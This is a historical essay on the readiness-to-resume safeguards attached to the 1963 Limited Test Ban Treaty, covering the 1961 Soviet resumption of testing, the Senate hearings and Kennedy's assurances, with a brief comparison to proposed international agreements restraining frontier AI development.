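# Readiness-to-Resume Safeguards in the 1963 Test Ban and Their Use in AI Agreements

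## What the 1963 treaty banned and what the four safeguards promised

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but leaves underground testing legal. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated it in Moscow, and it was the first agreement to regulate the nuclear competition between the two superpowers. The US government also made four domestic promises, called safeguards, that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted in return for supporting the treaty. Under one of these, readiness to resume, the United States would keep the people, sites and equipment it needed to restart atmospheric testing soon after deciding to do so.

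### What the treaty covers

Governments test nuclear weapons to learn whether a design works, how powerful it is, and how the explosion affects missiles, ships and radar. Atmospheric tests take place in the open air, where wind carries the radioactive debris away. Underwater tests show the effects on ships and submarines. A rocket carries the device up for tests in space or at very high altitude. In an underground test, the device explodes in a sealed shaft or tunnel, and the debris stays in the rock if the seal holds.

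Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1963) bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the air, in space and under water. According to the history that the U.S. Department of State publishes with the treaty text, the ban covers peaceful explosions because nobody could reliably tell them from weapon tests without extra controls. Underground explosions remain lawful as long as they leave no radioactive debris outside the borders of the state that sets them off. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) describe American and Soviet underground tests after 1963 that leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, and an understanding that spared both governments public criticism for the leaks.

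The final talks opened on 15 July 1963, and negotiators initialled a text on 25 July. Secretary of State Dean Rusk signed for the United States on 5 August, alongside foreign ministers Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union and Lord Home of Britain. The treaty entered into force on 10 October and has no end date. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) lists 125 parties. France and China never signed. They kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, 2003).

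### Why the ban was only partial

Public pressure for a ban came mostly from fallout, the radioactive dust that an open-air nuclear explosion scatters. In March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a force equal to eight million tons of TNT, but the actual force was about fifteen million. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the people of another atoll. Both groups fell ill, and one of the fishermen died.

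Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. The Baby Tooth Survey found a marked rise in strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in children born after large-scale testing began. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that designed and tested American nuclear weapons until 1975, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, though its internal studies raised doubts. A 2001 US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

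From 1958 the three governments sought a comprehensive test ban. A ban on open-air tests would have met the complaint about fallout, but stopping underground tests too would also slow the arms race and the spread of weapons to new countries. They failed because they could not agree on inspection. An atmospheric explosion is hard to hide because it leaves debris in the air and sends out sound waves and an electromagnetic pulse. An underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. In the summer of 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva proposed a network of about 170 land-based control posts. The experts expected it to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They accepted that inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors.

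Diplomats spent the next five years negotiating how many inspections to allow and who would carry them out. American officials in the early 1960s usually spoke of 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors. They later came down to between eight and ten, and then to seven. The Soviet Union sometimes offered two or three and sometimes none. The Americans argued for more partly on the basis of new data suggesting that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Burr and Montford call those data erroneous in hindsight. The Soviets objected to more than the number of inspections. Premier Nikita Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and later wrote in his memoirs that they would have found "we were in a relatively weak position".

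On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev dropped the demand for a comprehensive ban and offered to prohibit tests everywhere except underground, an idea that Moscow had rejected in 1961 and 1962. Each side trusted its own instruments to detect the prohibited tests, so inspectors did not have to enter either country, and the treaty contains no international verification. President John F. Kennedy told the Senate in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that the treaty prohibits "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police."

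The compromise addressed fallout and avoided the problem of inspection, but it did little to slow weapons development. Both powers kept working laboratories, active underground test sites and thousands of people who knew how to test a bomb, so either could resume atmospheric testing. The Soviet Union had done something similar on 1 September 1961, when it broke a moratorium (a suspension of testing without a treaty) that had lasted nearly three years.

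### The Joint Chiefs' statement of 12 August

Under the US Constitution a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so just over a third can block it. Senators in 1963 gave great weight to the military's opinion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. They advised the president and also testified to Congress in their own right. They had been against the treaty as late as July, and Burr and Montford judge that it would have failed if they had opposed it at the hearings.

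On 12 August the Joint Chiefs agreed on a secret eight-page paper, the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), which supported ratification. It contains two lists of four items each, which serve different purposes.

One is a list of criteria for judging the treaty. The Soviet Union should not have, or be able to reach, a significant lead in an important weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful Soviet cheating should not seriously harm the military balance. Withdrawal should be uncomplicated. If the treaty fell short on technology or cheating, it had to bring adequate advantages elsewhere. The Chiefs concluded that it did fall short on technology, because the United States could not catch up in very large weapons, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small battlefield ones by testing underground. They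 thought the political gains, including a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing, made up for this.

Readiness to resume is not on that list. The Chiefs raised it separately, alongside underground testing, as "a closely related matter" and expressly not as a criterion for judging the treaty. The criteria concerned what the three governments had written in Moscow, whereas readiness concerned what the United States would do at home afterwards, with its own money and without any Soviet say. The Chiefs still made readiness a condition of their support. In their closing paragraph, they accepted the treaty's risks only "if adequate safeguards are established".

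The other list sets out those safeguards. They are lettered a to d in the statement, and officials later called them Safeguards A to D.

Safeguard A called for underground test programmes that were "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing". The treaty already allowed underground tests, and the Chiefs wanted the government to conduct them at a rate that would keep improving American weapons in every area of military importance. Kimball and Boese describe this promise, together with more money for the laboratories, as what Kennedy gave in exchange for the Chiefs' endorsement.

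Safeguard B called for modern facilities at the weapons laboratories and for research programmes that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources". Under this safeguard, losing the people who knew how to design a weapon counted as a military risk, even if the laboratories kept their buildings.

Safeguard C, readiness to resume, required the United States to maintain "the facilities and resources necessary to institute promptly nuclear tests in the atmosphere". These would be needed if such tests were judged essential to national security, even without Soviet misconduct, or if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty or any of its terms. The safeguard covered only atmospheric tests, although the treaty also banned tests in space and under water. The statement did not define "promptly" in days or months, so others had to argue over how long the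 restart time (the interval between a decision to resume and the first useful test) could acceptably be.

The Chiefs were mainly concerned about "an abrupt abrogation by the Soviets" followed by a large series of atmospheric tests. As long as the safeguards were in place, they considered the progress the Soviets might make by secret testing "a relatively minor factor" in the military balance. A sudden or secret return to a banned activity to gain a lead is usually called breakout.

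Safeguard D called for better means to monitor the treaty, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. It is the only one of the four with a built-in limit, since the improvements had to be "within feasible and practical limits". The treaty provided no inspectors, so the United States would have to rely on its own aircraft, sensors and intelligence services to judge compliance. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense at the time, recalled forty years later that one military concern about monitoring was that the Soviets might test behind the moon.

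Kennedy promised all four safeguards to Senate leaders, and on 24 September the Senate consented to ratification by 80 votes to 19.

### A right, a capacity and a decision

The right to withdraw from the treaty, the capacity to resume testing, and the decision to resume are distinct but easy to confuse. Kennedy's message to the Senate covers the right to withdraw in one numbered point and readiness to resume in two others, but has no separate point on the decision to resume.

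Article IV lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. This right does not lapse and takes no effort to keep, but a government that had closed its test sites and dispersed its crews could withdraw and still be unable to carry out the tests the treaty had banned.

Safeguard C was meant to supply the capacity to resume testing, which no article of the treaty mentions. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs had asked for draft articles that expressly authorised preparations for testing. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1961-1964* (Poole, 2011) recounts that officials deleted them on the understanding that American negotiators would make it perfectly clear in the talks that such preparations were proper. The 1963 treaty bans explosions but not preparations for them,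 so the United States could rehearse. A New Zealand Press Association report from September 1964, *Nuclear Tests*, describes plans for a "dry run" near Johnston Island in the Pacific the following month, with aircraft and unloaded weapons but no nuclear explosives. The Defense Department and the AEC were then considering how to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet abrogation, about as long as the treaty's notice period.

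Political leaders must still decide whether to use the right and the capacity to resume atmospheric testing. Safeguard C has no automatic trigger. Even after a proven violation, a president could protest, wait, test more underground, or judge that the Soviet gain was too small to matter. Kennedy said the United States would be ready to resume "if the actions of others so require", which leaves open who would determine that and on what evidence.

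The same separation is useful for proposals to restrain artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs. A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to limit or pause the development of more capable AI. None exists yet. The summit between the American and Chinese presidents in September 2026 produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for a dialogue in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. But designs for a restraint agreement are fairly detailed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature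 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also restrict frontier research. Companies could keep serving their existing models under such rules, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Finke would include a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. In Gan's account, a government that discovers a violation would restart development if the position it would recover is worth the added cost and risk. Whether it could restart in time depends on its capacity, and the 1963 safeguards are a precedent for promising that capacity in advance.

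## What being caught unready cost in 1961

Staying ready to resume costs money every year, even if nobody ever resumes. To judge whether that is worth paying for, a government has to estimate what it would lose if its counterpart (the other main party to an agreement) went back to the banned activity and found it unready. The unready government would lose time, and its first results might be poor because it had to hurry. How much that matters depends on what the counterpart gains in the meantime. The officials who argued about readiness in 1963 had one real case to go on, from 1961.

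*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) is an insider's account of that case. William Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, and was the senior scientist of the 1962 Pacific tests. The AEC commissioned his history as background for anyone who might have to resume atmospheric testing again. He died before finishing it, and four colleagues edited the text and wrote an epilogue. The editors believed the United States could not safely give up testing, so their lessons call for more caution than Ogle's dates and figures.

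### How the United States wound down its test sites

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the three governments negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union tested until 3 November and then stopped too. Eisenhower extended the pause to the end of 1959 and let it expire, saying that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. The moratorium continued for its last 20 months on the basis of those two statements.

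The United States had one test site in Nevada and another, for its larger explosions, at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. By April 1959 senior officials at the AEC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House had all come to expect any future tests to be underground or in deep space. According to Ogle, apparently none of them thought fallout from new tests would be a serious hazard. But they expected public fear of fallout to lead to at least an atmospheric ban, and they stopped paying to maintain the capacity for atmospheric tests, which they did not expect to use.

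Joint Task Force 7 ran the Pacific tests. In 1959 three senior officers recommended cutting its posts by 80 per cent and closing its scientific group, which had handled the technical work for more than ten years. The group closed on 31 August. Ogle thinks the closure was possibly the most serious step in the rundown, because the remaining staff no longer had anyone to tell them what the experimenters needed. The task force went from about 1,000 people on Eniwetok at the start of 1959 to about 20 by mid-December, although the official aim was still to be able to resume testing there within 12 months.

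Even that aim did not last. In late January 1960 James Douglas, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told military planners to suspend work on weapons-effects tests that had to take place in the atmosphere or under water. In March a study group concluded that the 12-month capability was no longer justified. It reported that the AEC planned to cut contractor staff at Eniwetok from 450 to 300 by July, and the annual cost from $8.6 million to about $5 million, supposedly without much effect on readiness before mid-1961. The group recommended leaving the atoll with caretakers, even though it noted that the military increasingly needed data that large atmospheric or underwater explosions could best supply.

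On 1 July 1960 the AEC handed Eniwetok over to the Pacific Missile Range, and Joint Task Force 7 shrank to a planning staff. In a draft manual of March 1961, the task force argued that a small staff with up-to-date plans and records could preserve the know-how. The Pentagon dissolved the task force on 30 June 1961, nine weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Nevada did better, partly by luck. Miners kept digging tunnels there, some for weapon tests and some for research on detecting underground explosions. Test crews found work on an experimental nuclear rocket and plans for peaceful explosions. Los Alamos wanted deep vertical holes for its own tests but got few. Ogle thought the money went to the wrong kind of site for developing weapons.

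Diplomacy also held back preparations. In the spring of 1961, General Austin Betts, who ran the AEC's military division, warned that news of them might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. In July, reporters toured the Nevada site and wrote about the tunnels, and Betts told the laboratories that his guidance was to do nothing the press could pick up. By the end of August, nobody had authorised new vertical holes, and the AEC had not ordered the special cable that carries measurements out of an underground test.

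### The Soviet series and the American return

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It held its first test two days later and carried out 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton (a million tons of TNT). These figures come from John Foster's foreword to Ogle's history. Foster, who directed the Livermore design laboratory in 1961, puts the largest explosion at 63 megatons, while *The Last Big Bang* (McGuire and Meade, 2016) puts it at 50. A series this large needed long preparation, and Kennedy concluded that the Soviets had been preparing while their diplomats negotiated.

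The American response went as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 1961 | The AEC lifts its secrecy limits on preparations and aims for a test on 14 September |
| 3 September | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offer Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests |
| 5 September | After two more Soviet tests, Kennedy announces that the United States will resume underground |
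| 9 September | Khrushchev rejects the offer |
| 15 September | First American underground test, in Nevada |
| 10 October | The AEC estimates that opening a new Pacific site will take at least six months |
| 2 November | Kennedy announces that he has ordered preparations for atmospheric tests, to be ready by 1 March |
| 29 November | A committee of the National Security Council recommends 1 April instead |
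| 25 April 1962 | First atmospheric test, near Christmas Island in the Pacific |
| 8 July | First successful high-altitude test, above Johnston Island |
| 3 November | Last high-altitude test |

The underground response came 14 days after the first Soviet explosion, but Los Alamos could have fired a small test on 10 or 11 September. Kennedy wanted a Livermore test to go first because foreign observers were more likely to notice it, and he did not want two tests on one day. Los Alamos had to wait until the 16th, and its director, Norris Bradbury, was "hopping mad".

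The atmospheric response took nearly eight months. In September 1961, AEC and Air Force planners worked out a quick way to test by dropping existing bombs from aircraft with very few instruments. One Pentagon official thought this might take only weeks. But Kennedy did not want to test in the atmosphere unless he had to. His November guidelines allowed a test only if it would yield important information that the United States could not reasonably get any other way, and if the military need outweighed the harm of fallout.

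The planners also needed somewhere to test. Austin McGuire, the Los Alamos physicist whose memoir is *The Last Big Bang*, sailed around the central Pacific on a Navy ship to look at uninhabited islands. He rejected Jarvis Island, where his party estimated there were a million terns. He thought Baker Island would be suitable, though a test there might obliterate it. In the end, aircraft dropped 24 devices near Christmas Island. McGuire and Meade list the yields of the Los Alamos devices among them as ranging from 43 kilotons to three megatons.

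### What the hurry cost

Foster calls the experience "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". Ogle's account of the first weeks supports the first two descriptions. Betts told the laboratories that keeping to the schedule mattered more than what the first test would measure. On 1 September, before the news of the first Soviet explosion, Bradbury reported that his senior staff unanimously thought the plan "insane", because the United States might be tricked into testing first. In Nevada a blade cut through a cable, and the crew urgently needed 10,000 feet to replace it, which they took from the nuclear rocket programme. AEC managers warned that very quick tests would use up the cable meant for later and better ones.

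The AEC had planned to use the tunnels for explosions of up to 100 kilotons, but by late November radioactive contamination from the first tests had made its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, doubt that it could do more than a few such tests a year in one group of tunnels. This was one reason some devices were moved to the list for atmospheric testing.

The high-altitude tests went worst. In November 1961 the Pentagon thought that preparing a series of three properly would take 12 to 18 months, but planners had four or five. In early June 1962 the range safety ship lost track of the first rocket, and the commanders destroyed its warhead in flight. The next rocket broke up 59 seconds after launch and scattered debris over Johnston Island. Investigators found that dummy warheads fixed to the outside of the rocket had disturbed the flow of exhaust gas. The Bluegill test succeeded only at the fourth attempt,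 in late October. Some of these failures might have happened even without the rush, because rockets often failed in that period.

The dollar cost of being unready is harder to estimate, because Ogle's material does not separate out the extra cost of haste. Betts estimated in September 1961 that the AEC would need more than $80 million for testing in that financial year, while the planned cut at Eniwetok had saved $3.6 million a year. Comparing these figures overstates the financial case for readiness, because most of the $80 million was for tests and future sites that the government would have had to fund anyway.

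Ogle's editors argue that the worst damage appeared later. During the moratorium the laboratories had put some weapons into service without testing them, and underground tests in the 1960s showed that several had serious faults. This damage came from not testing at all for almost three years, and resuming atmospheric tests faster would have done little about it. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, so it did not bring back that danger.

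### How much of the delay was technical

The United States resumed atmospheric testing 236 days after the Soviet Union did. Kennedy took 62 days to announce that he had ordered preparations, and the preparations took the other 174, close to the AEC's estimate of six months for a new Pacific site. If he had given the order on 5 September, when he ordered underground tests, the same preparations would have ended in late February. So hesitation in Washington accounts for about eight weeks of the delay, and most of the rest looks technical.

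How late the United States was, and why, depends on what counts as the first useful test. The delay looks technical only for the kind of test series the laboratories wanted. If the aim had been only to answer the Soviet Union with an explosion in the open air, aircraft could probably have dropped a bomb that autumn. Kennedy chose not to, so by that standard nearly all of the delay was political.

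The two kinds of delay also affect each other. Harold Brown, then director of Livermore, argued in March 1961 for cutting the preparation time for underground tests from six months to about two, partly because a long preparation time gave leaders an excuse to put off deciding. Bradbury saw no need for urgency, since testing was unlikely to stop again soon once it restarted.

Keeping Eniwetok may not have helped. Ogle believed that if the United States had maintained the atoll, it would have used it in 1962, but he doubted that the tests would have taken place any sooner or that the designers would have learned any more from them. McGuire thought that the United States could not have used Eniwetok anyway, because of international concern about the Marshallese. The State Department had been making a similar objection since 1958.

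The standard that officials abandoned in 1960 was also weak. It promised a restart within 12 months, and the United States restarted in less than eight even though it had dismantled almost everything. In May 1961 Betts expected an overseas series comparable to the earlier ones to take 18 to 24 months to prepare. The actual series took under six months from Kennedy's announcement, because the planners accepted simpler tests and many experienced people were still available. Ogle writes that most of the experienced testing staff had stayed. His editors say this was good fortune and owed little to contingency planning. They conclude that people stay available if they have useful related work, which is a more modest claim than that the government should have kept the Pacific base open.

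### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet test series lasted 65 days. Even if the United States had been able to resume atmospheric testing in three months, it would have started after the Soviets had finished. That readiness could only have shortened the period when only the Soviet Union had new results.

Some American scientists thought those results mattered. Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of testing, told Kennedy in December 1961 that the Soviets had taken the lead in "clean" explosives, which produce less fallout. Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos was more worried about what they were learning from high-altitude explosions, which can disrupt radar and communications. Longmire's concern is more persuasive. In July, Bradbury and a colleague had seen no great urgency about high-altitude tests because both sides were equally ignorant, but that was no longer a safe assumption once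 the Soviets had tested. The United States also took longest to respond in this area.

The most visible Soviet lead, in very large bombs, had less to do with readiness. On 27 October 1961 Seaborg told Kennedy that the AEC could quickly produce a weapon of 50 to 100 megatons, and Kennedy apparently told him to forget it. The Joint Chiefs said in 1963 that the United States could not catch up in very large weapons under the treaty, but it was behind partly by choice. All of these judgements came from people who had not seen the Soviet data, and none of them shows that the head start changed the military balance.

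### Whether readiness would have deterred the resumption

The events of 1961 give little support to the argument for deterrence, which is that a government has less reason to break an agreement if its rival can answer at once, because it gains less from surprise. That summer, a panel of scientists advising Kennedy thought the Soviets might be under considerable pressure to test because they wanted a mobile nuclear force. That motive would have been just as strong if Eniwetok had been fully staffed. American newspapers had also reported on the tunnels, so the Soviets must have known that the United States could test underground fairly soon, but they tested anyway.

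American preparations may even have made it easier for the Soviet Union to defend resuming tests. In its announcement, the Soviet government said that the United States was on the threshold of underground testing and was waiting for a pretext. It also complained that France, an American ally, had been testing while the Soviet Union held back. The Soviet government would probably have found some justification anyway, and its own preparations must have begun well before the summer. Without internal Soviet evidence, nobody can say whether a stronger American capacity would have changed the decision. The argument for readiness is stronger as a case for limiting the damage after the other side resumes testing.

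Kennedy said in 1961 that if the Soviets "fool us twice, it is our fault". But he did not think standing ready was a reliable remedy. Early in 1962 he said any future agreement must provide for inspection of preparations as well as tests, because "we cannot keep top flight scientists concentrating on the preparation of an experiment" that might never take place. The following year the Joint Chiefs, who feared another abrupt Soviet return to testing, asked him to promise something very close to keeping scientists on such work.

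## Writing the conditions and attaching them to the treaty

In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs treated readiness to resume testing as one of the criteria a treaty had to meet. Four weeks later they had made it a condition of their support, and by mid-September Kennedy had promised it to the Senate in writing.

### From six criteria to four

On 16 July, a day after the final talks opened in Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent McNamara their views on a ban that left underground testing legal. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) lists six criteria. The United States must not lose significant ground by giving up the banned tests, and the Soviet Union must not gain any by testing in secret. The United States had to test underground fast enough to keep improving its weapons, and it had to stay ready to test in the atmosphere. Withdrawal should be simple, and the government must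 be willing to withdraw on "reasonable evidence" of a violation.

The Chiefs doubted that the treaty could meet either criterion on the military balance. They thought the Soviets probably knew more about very large bombs and about how nuclear explosions affect missiles, so a ban would hurt the United States more. They also thought the Soviets could conduct some tests undetected, such as an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons high above the remote southern hemisphere. They called the treaty "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only overriding nonmilitary reasons could put it in the national interest.

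Once negotiators had initialled the text, the Chiefs asked about those reasons. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, Taylor (1963) asked how far the treaty would reduce tension, restrain the arms race and deepen the split in the communist bloc, and why Moscow now wanted a treaty it had rejected before. He hoped to finish the Chiefs' study by 14 August, in time for the Senate hearings.

By 12 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff had become less worried about cheating and had rewritten their criteria, leaving four. Only the one about compensating advantages was new. Without it they could hardly have endorsed a treaty that, by their own account, failed the criterion on technology.

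Underground testing and readiness were now safeguards rather than criteria. A run-down American test organisation would have been a reason to reject the treaty under the July criteria, but the August statement treated it as a weakness that the president and Congress could repair with money. The willingness to withdraw did not become a safeguard. The Chiefs mentioned "the determination to resume atmospheric testing promptly" in August, but Safeguard C covers only facilities and resources. Congress could fund those in advance, while the determination would have to come from whoever was president at the time.

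The safeguards were probably not the only reason the Chiefs supported the treaty. Poole writes in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1961-1964* that civilian leaders considered winning that support one of Taylor's main achievements. The other service chiefs tended to see Taylor as the civilians' representative to them.

The Chiefs' most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" would gradually weaken American and allied willingness to spend money and effort on defence. They therefore wanted ratification to come with evidence that the United States meant to maintain and improve its military position. The safeguards had to protect against both a Soviet breakout and Americans losing interest, a danger that would grow the longer the Soviets complied.

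### The Senate hearings

Taylor presented the safeguards to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 August. Senators from the armed services and atomic energy committees also took part. The FAS Newsletter's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reviews the testimony in detail. The newsletter's publisher, the Federation of American Scientists, supported the treaty and had sent two witnesses.

Most witnesses supported the treaty, including Rusk, McNamara, Seaborg and Bradbury. The main opponents were Teller, Foster and Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the AEC. Opponents argued that the United States still needed atmospheric tests to develop very large bombs, check that its missile sites would survive an attack, build a missile defence, and make sure its warheads could get through a Soviet one.

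McNamara replied that the United States had repeatedly chosen not to build very large bombs, because smaller ones destroyed more targets for the same money. He said uncertainty about missile sites was a reason to build many of them, far apart and with generous safety margins. Brown, who by then ran research at the Pentagon, said most of the difficulty in missile defence was in spotting, tracking and hitting incoming warheads, which had little to do with nuclear testing. McNamara conceded that underground tests could not fully show how well a warhead getting through Soviet defences would withstand blast, but said even unlimited testing would have left the Americans uncertain about the design of the Soviet system.

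Two witnesses differed on how quickly the United States would need to resume testing. Teller imagined that the Soviets had already built and installed a missile defence and needed only to prove that it worked. They could then abrogate the treaty in a day and set off 100 or 500 explosions in the following week, he said, while the United States would be lucky to begin meaningful tests in three months. George Kistiakowsky, formerly Eisenhower's science adviser, told senators worried about the treaty's 90-day notice period that the wait was tolerable because a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop.

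Neither argument strongly supports paying for a very fast restart. Even a one-month restart would have been too slow if Teller was right, while several months would have been soon enough if Kistiakowsky was. Teller's scenario was also far-fetched, since the Soviets had needed 65 days for 45 tests in 1961, and Brown's testimony undercut the idea that a burst of explosions could show that a missile defence worked. Other technical witnesses said that the United States did not have to resume testing immediately after a violation. Yet hardly anyone at the hearings questioned the need for the safeguards.

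Senators asked the Chiefs whether they would have backed the treaty if the negotiators had not already initialled it. According to Time magazine, General Earle Wheeler of the Army said he would probably have reached the same decision. The heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps also stood by their support, but General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force expressed doubts. LeMay's successor at Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, opposed the treaty outright.

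The committee recommended the treaty by 16 votes to 1. Time reported that the vote was less decisive than it looked, because several senators in the majority reserved the right to change their minds. Russell Long of Louisiana, who cast the only vote against, said he would probably support ratification if the administration could settle certain doubts.

A second inquiry, by the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was much more hostile. Senator John Stennis of Mississippi chaired the subcommittee, which had been studying test bans since September 1962. It met behind closed doors because the evidence was secret. The record of its 1963 hearings, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Military aspects and implications of nuclear test ban proposals and related matters*, runs to 996 pages. The subcommittee could not clear and print it before the debate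 ended, so senators who wanted to read the transcripts had to go to its office.

Six of the seven members signed a 25-page report, which the subcommittee was handing out as the Senate debate began on 9 September. As quoted in Time's *The Congress*, they found "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages" in the treaty. The FAS Newsletter argued that the report lost influence because it was so plainly military. The report quoted only three American generals and the Soviet defence minister.

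Stennis (1963), in *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban*, had already told the Senate that he would vote against ratification. He asked much the same question as the Joint Chiefs, whether anything in the treaty made up for its military risks. He found nothing that did, while the Chiefs thought the political gains were enough. The safeguards could not settle that disagreement, because it was about the value of a split between Moscow and Beijing or a slower spread of nuclear weapons.

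### Kennedy's eight assurances

The Senate's party leaders, Democrat Mike Mansfield and Republican Everett Dirksen, met Kennedy on 9 September and suggested that he restate his policy in writing. Dirksen announced the same day that he would vote for the treaty. He expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming some senators' fears, according to *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Kennedy dated the letter 10 September, and Dirksen read it to the Senate the next day.

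Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test*, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four of them match the safeguards, though in a different order.

| Assurance | What Kennedy promised | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To carry on underground testing vigorously, with the necessary equipment, facilities, personnel and funds | A |
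| 2 | To maintain a posture of readiness to resume testing in the banned environments | C |
| 3 | To expand and improve detection as required | D |
| 4 | That the treaty does not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war | None |
| 5 | To respond if anyone uses Cuba to get around the treaty | None |
| 6 | That the treaty does not amount to recognising East Germany | None |
| 7 | To maintain strong weapons laboratories, and forces able to destroy an aggressor even after a surprise attack | B |
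| 8 | To keep developing nuclear explosives for peaceful uses | None |

The Chiefs had asked only for the ability to resume testing in the atmosphere, and Kennedy's readiness promise also covered space and underwater tests. But they had wanted the means to start "promptly", and he promised only a "posture". He wrote that the United States could resume "forthwith" after a Soviet violation, but this described its legal right, and he gave no restart time or budget. He also wrote that he was confident Congress would support these policies, which would depend on its funding votes every year.

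The promise was hard to reconcile with Kennedy's warning in early 1962 about keeping top scientists on standby. When a reporter asked him on 12 September what had changed, Kennedy replied that he had been talking about a comprehensive ban (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Because this treaty allowed underground tests, he said, the scientists would have real work and the laboratories would stay active. His answer is good for weapon designers but weaker for the crews who flew aircraft, launched rockets and ran a Pacific test site, because underground testing in Nevada would not keep those crews in practice. On the day of the Senate vote, the letter *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* quoted the 1962 warning back to Kennedy.

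### What was legally binding

Kennedy could have made the commitments in several legal forms. The stronger forms would have been harder for a later government to drop, but some required other countries' consent.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's letter | The president who signs it, as a political promise | That president or any successor | Kennedy's eight assurances |
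| Senate understanding or declaration | No other country; it records how the Senate reads the treaty or what policy it expects | In practice, later presidents and Congresses | The safeguards attached to two treaties in 1990 |
| Condition on US policy in the Senate's resolution | Later presidents, if the treaty takes effect | Disputed, but harder than revising a letter | The safeguards proposed in 1999 |
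| Reservation | The United States towards the other parties, who have to accept the changed terms | The United States can usually withdraw it | None adopted in 1963 |
| Statute | The US government, including its spending | A later Congress, by passing another law | The 1993 ban on spending for atmospheric readiness |
| Treaty article | Every party | A majority of the parties, including all three original ones | Article IV, on withdrawal |

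Safeguard C had no legal force in 1963. Kennedy was assassinated ten weeks after signing the letter, and the promise bound his successor, Lyndon Johnson, only politically. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a history of the safeguards for the Congressional Research Service, Medalia (2009) reports that President Gerald Ford redefined Safeguard C in January 1976. Ford removed the word "promptly" and kept only a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric tests, and he did not need a Senate vote to do so.

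Senators could accept such a weak form because Congress controlled the budget. Most of what the Chiefs wanted was spending, and a letter or declaration cannot appropriate money. A statute could have appropriated it, but Congress usually funds such programmes one year at a time, so the promise would still have needed renewing. A treaty article would have lasted longer, but the United States would have had to negotiate it with the Soviet Union, which would presumably have gained the same written right to prepare.

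Several senators wanted to attach formal understandings or reservations to the treaty. Thomas Dodd of Connecticut submitted a set of understandings on 11 September. The Senate voted on reservations on 23 September, and the tallies here come from Voteview (1963), a database of congressional votes. Barry Goldwater, the leading contender for the Republican presidential nomination, proposed making ratification depend on the removal of Soviet nuclear weapons and military personnel from Cuba, with United Nations inspection. The Senate rejected this by 75 votes to 17. John Tower of Texas proposed delaying the treaty until the parties added on-site inspection, and lost by 76 to 16. His other reservation, which would have required Moscow to pay its debts for United Nations peace operations first, lost by 82 to 11.

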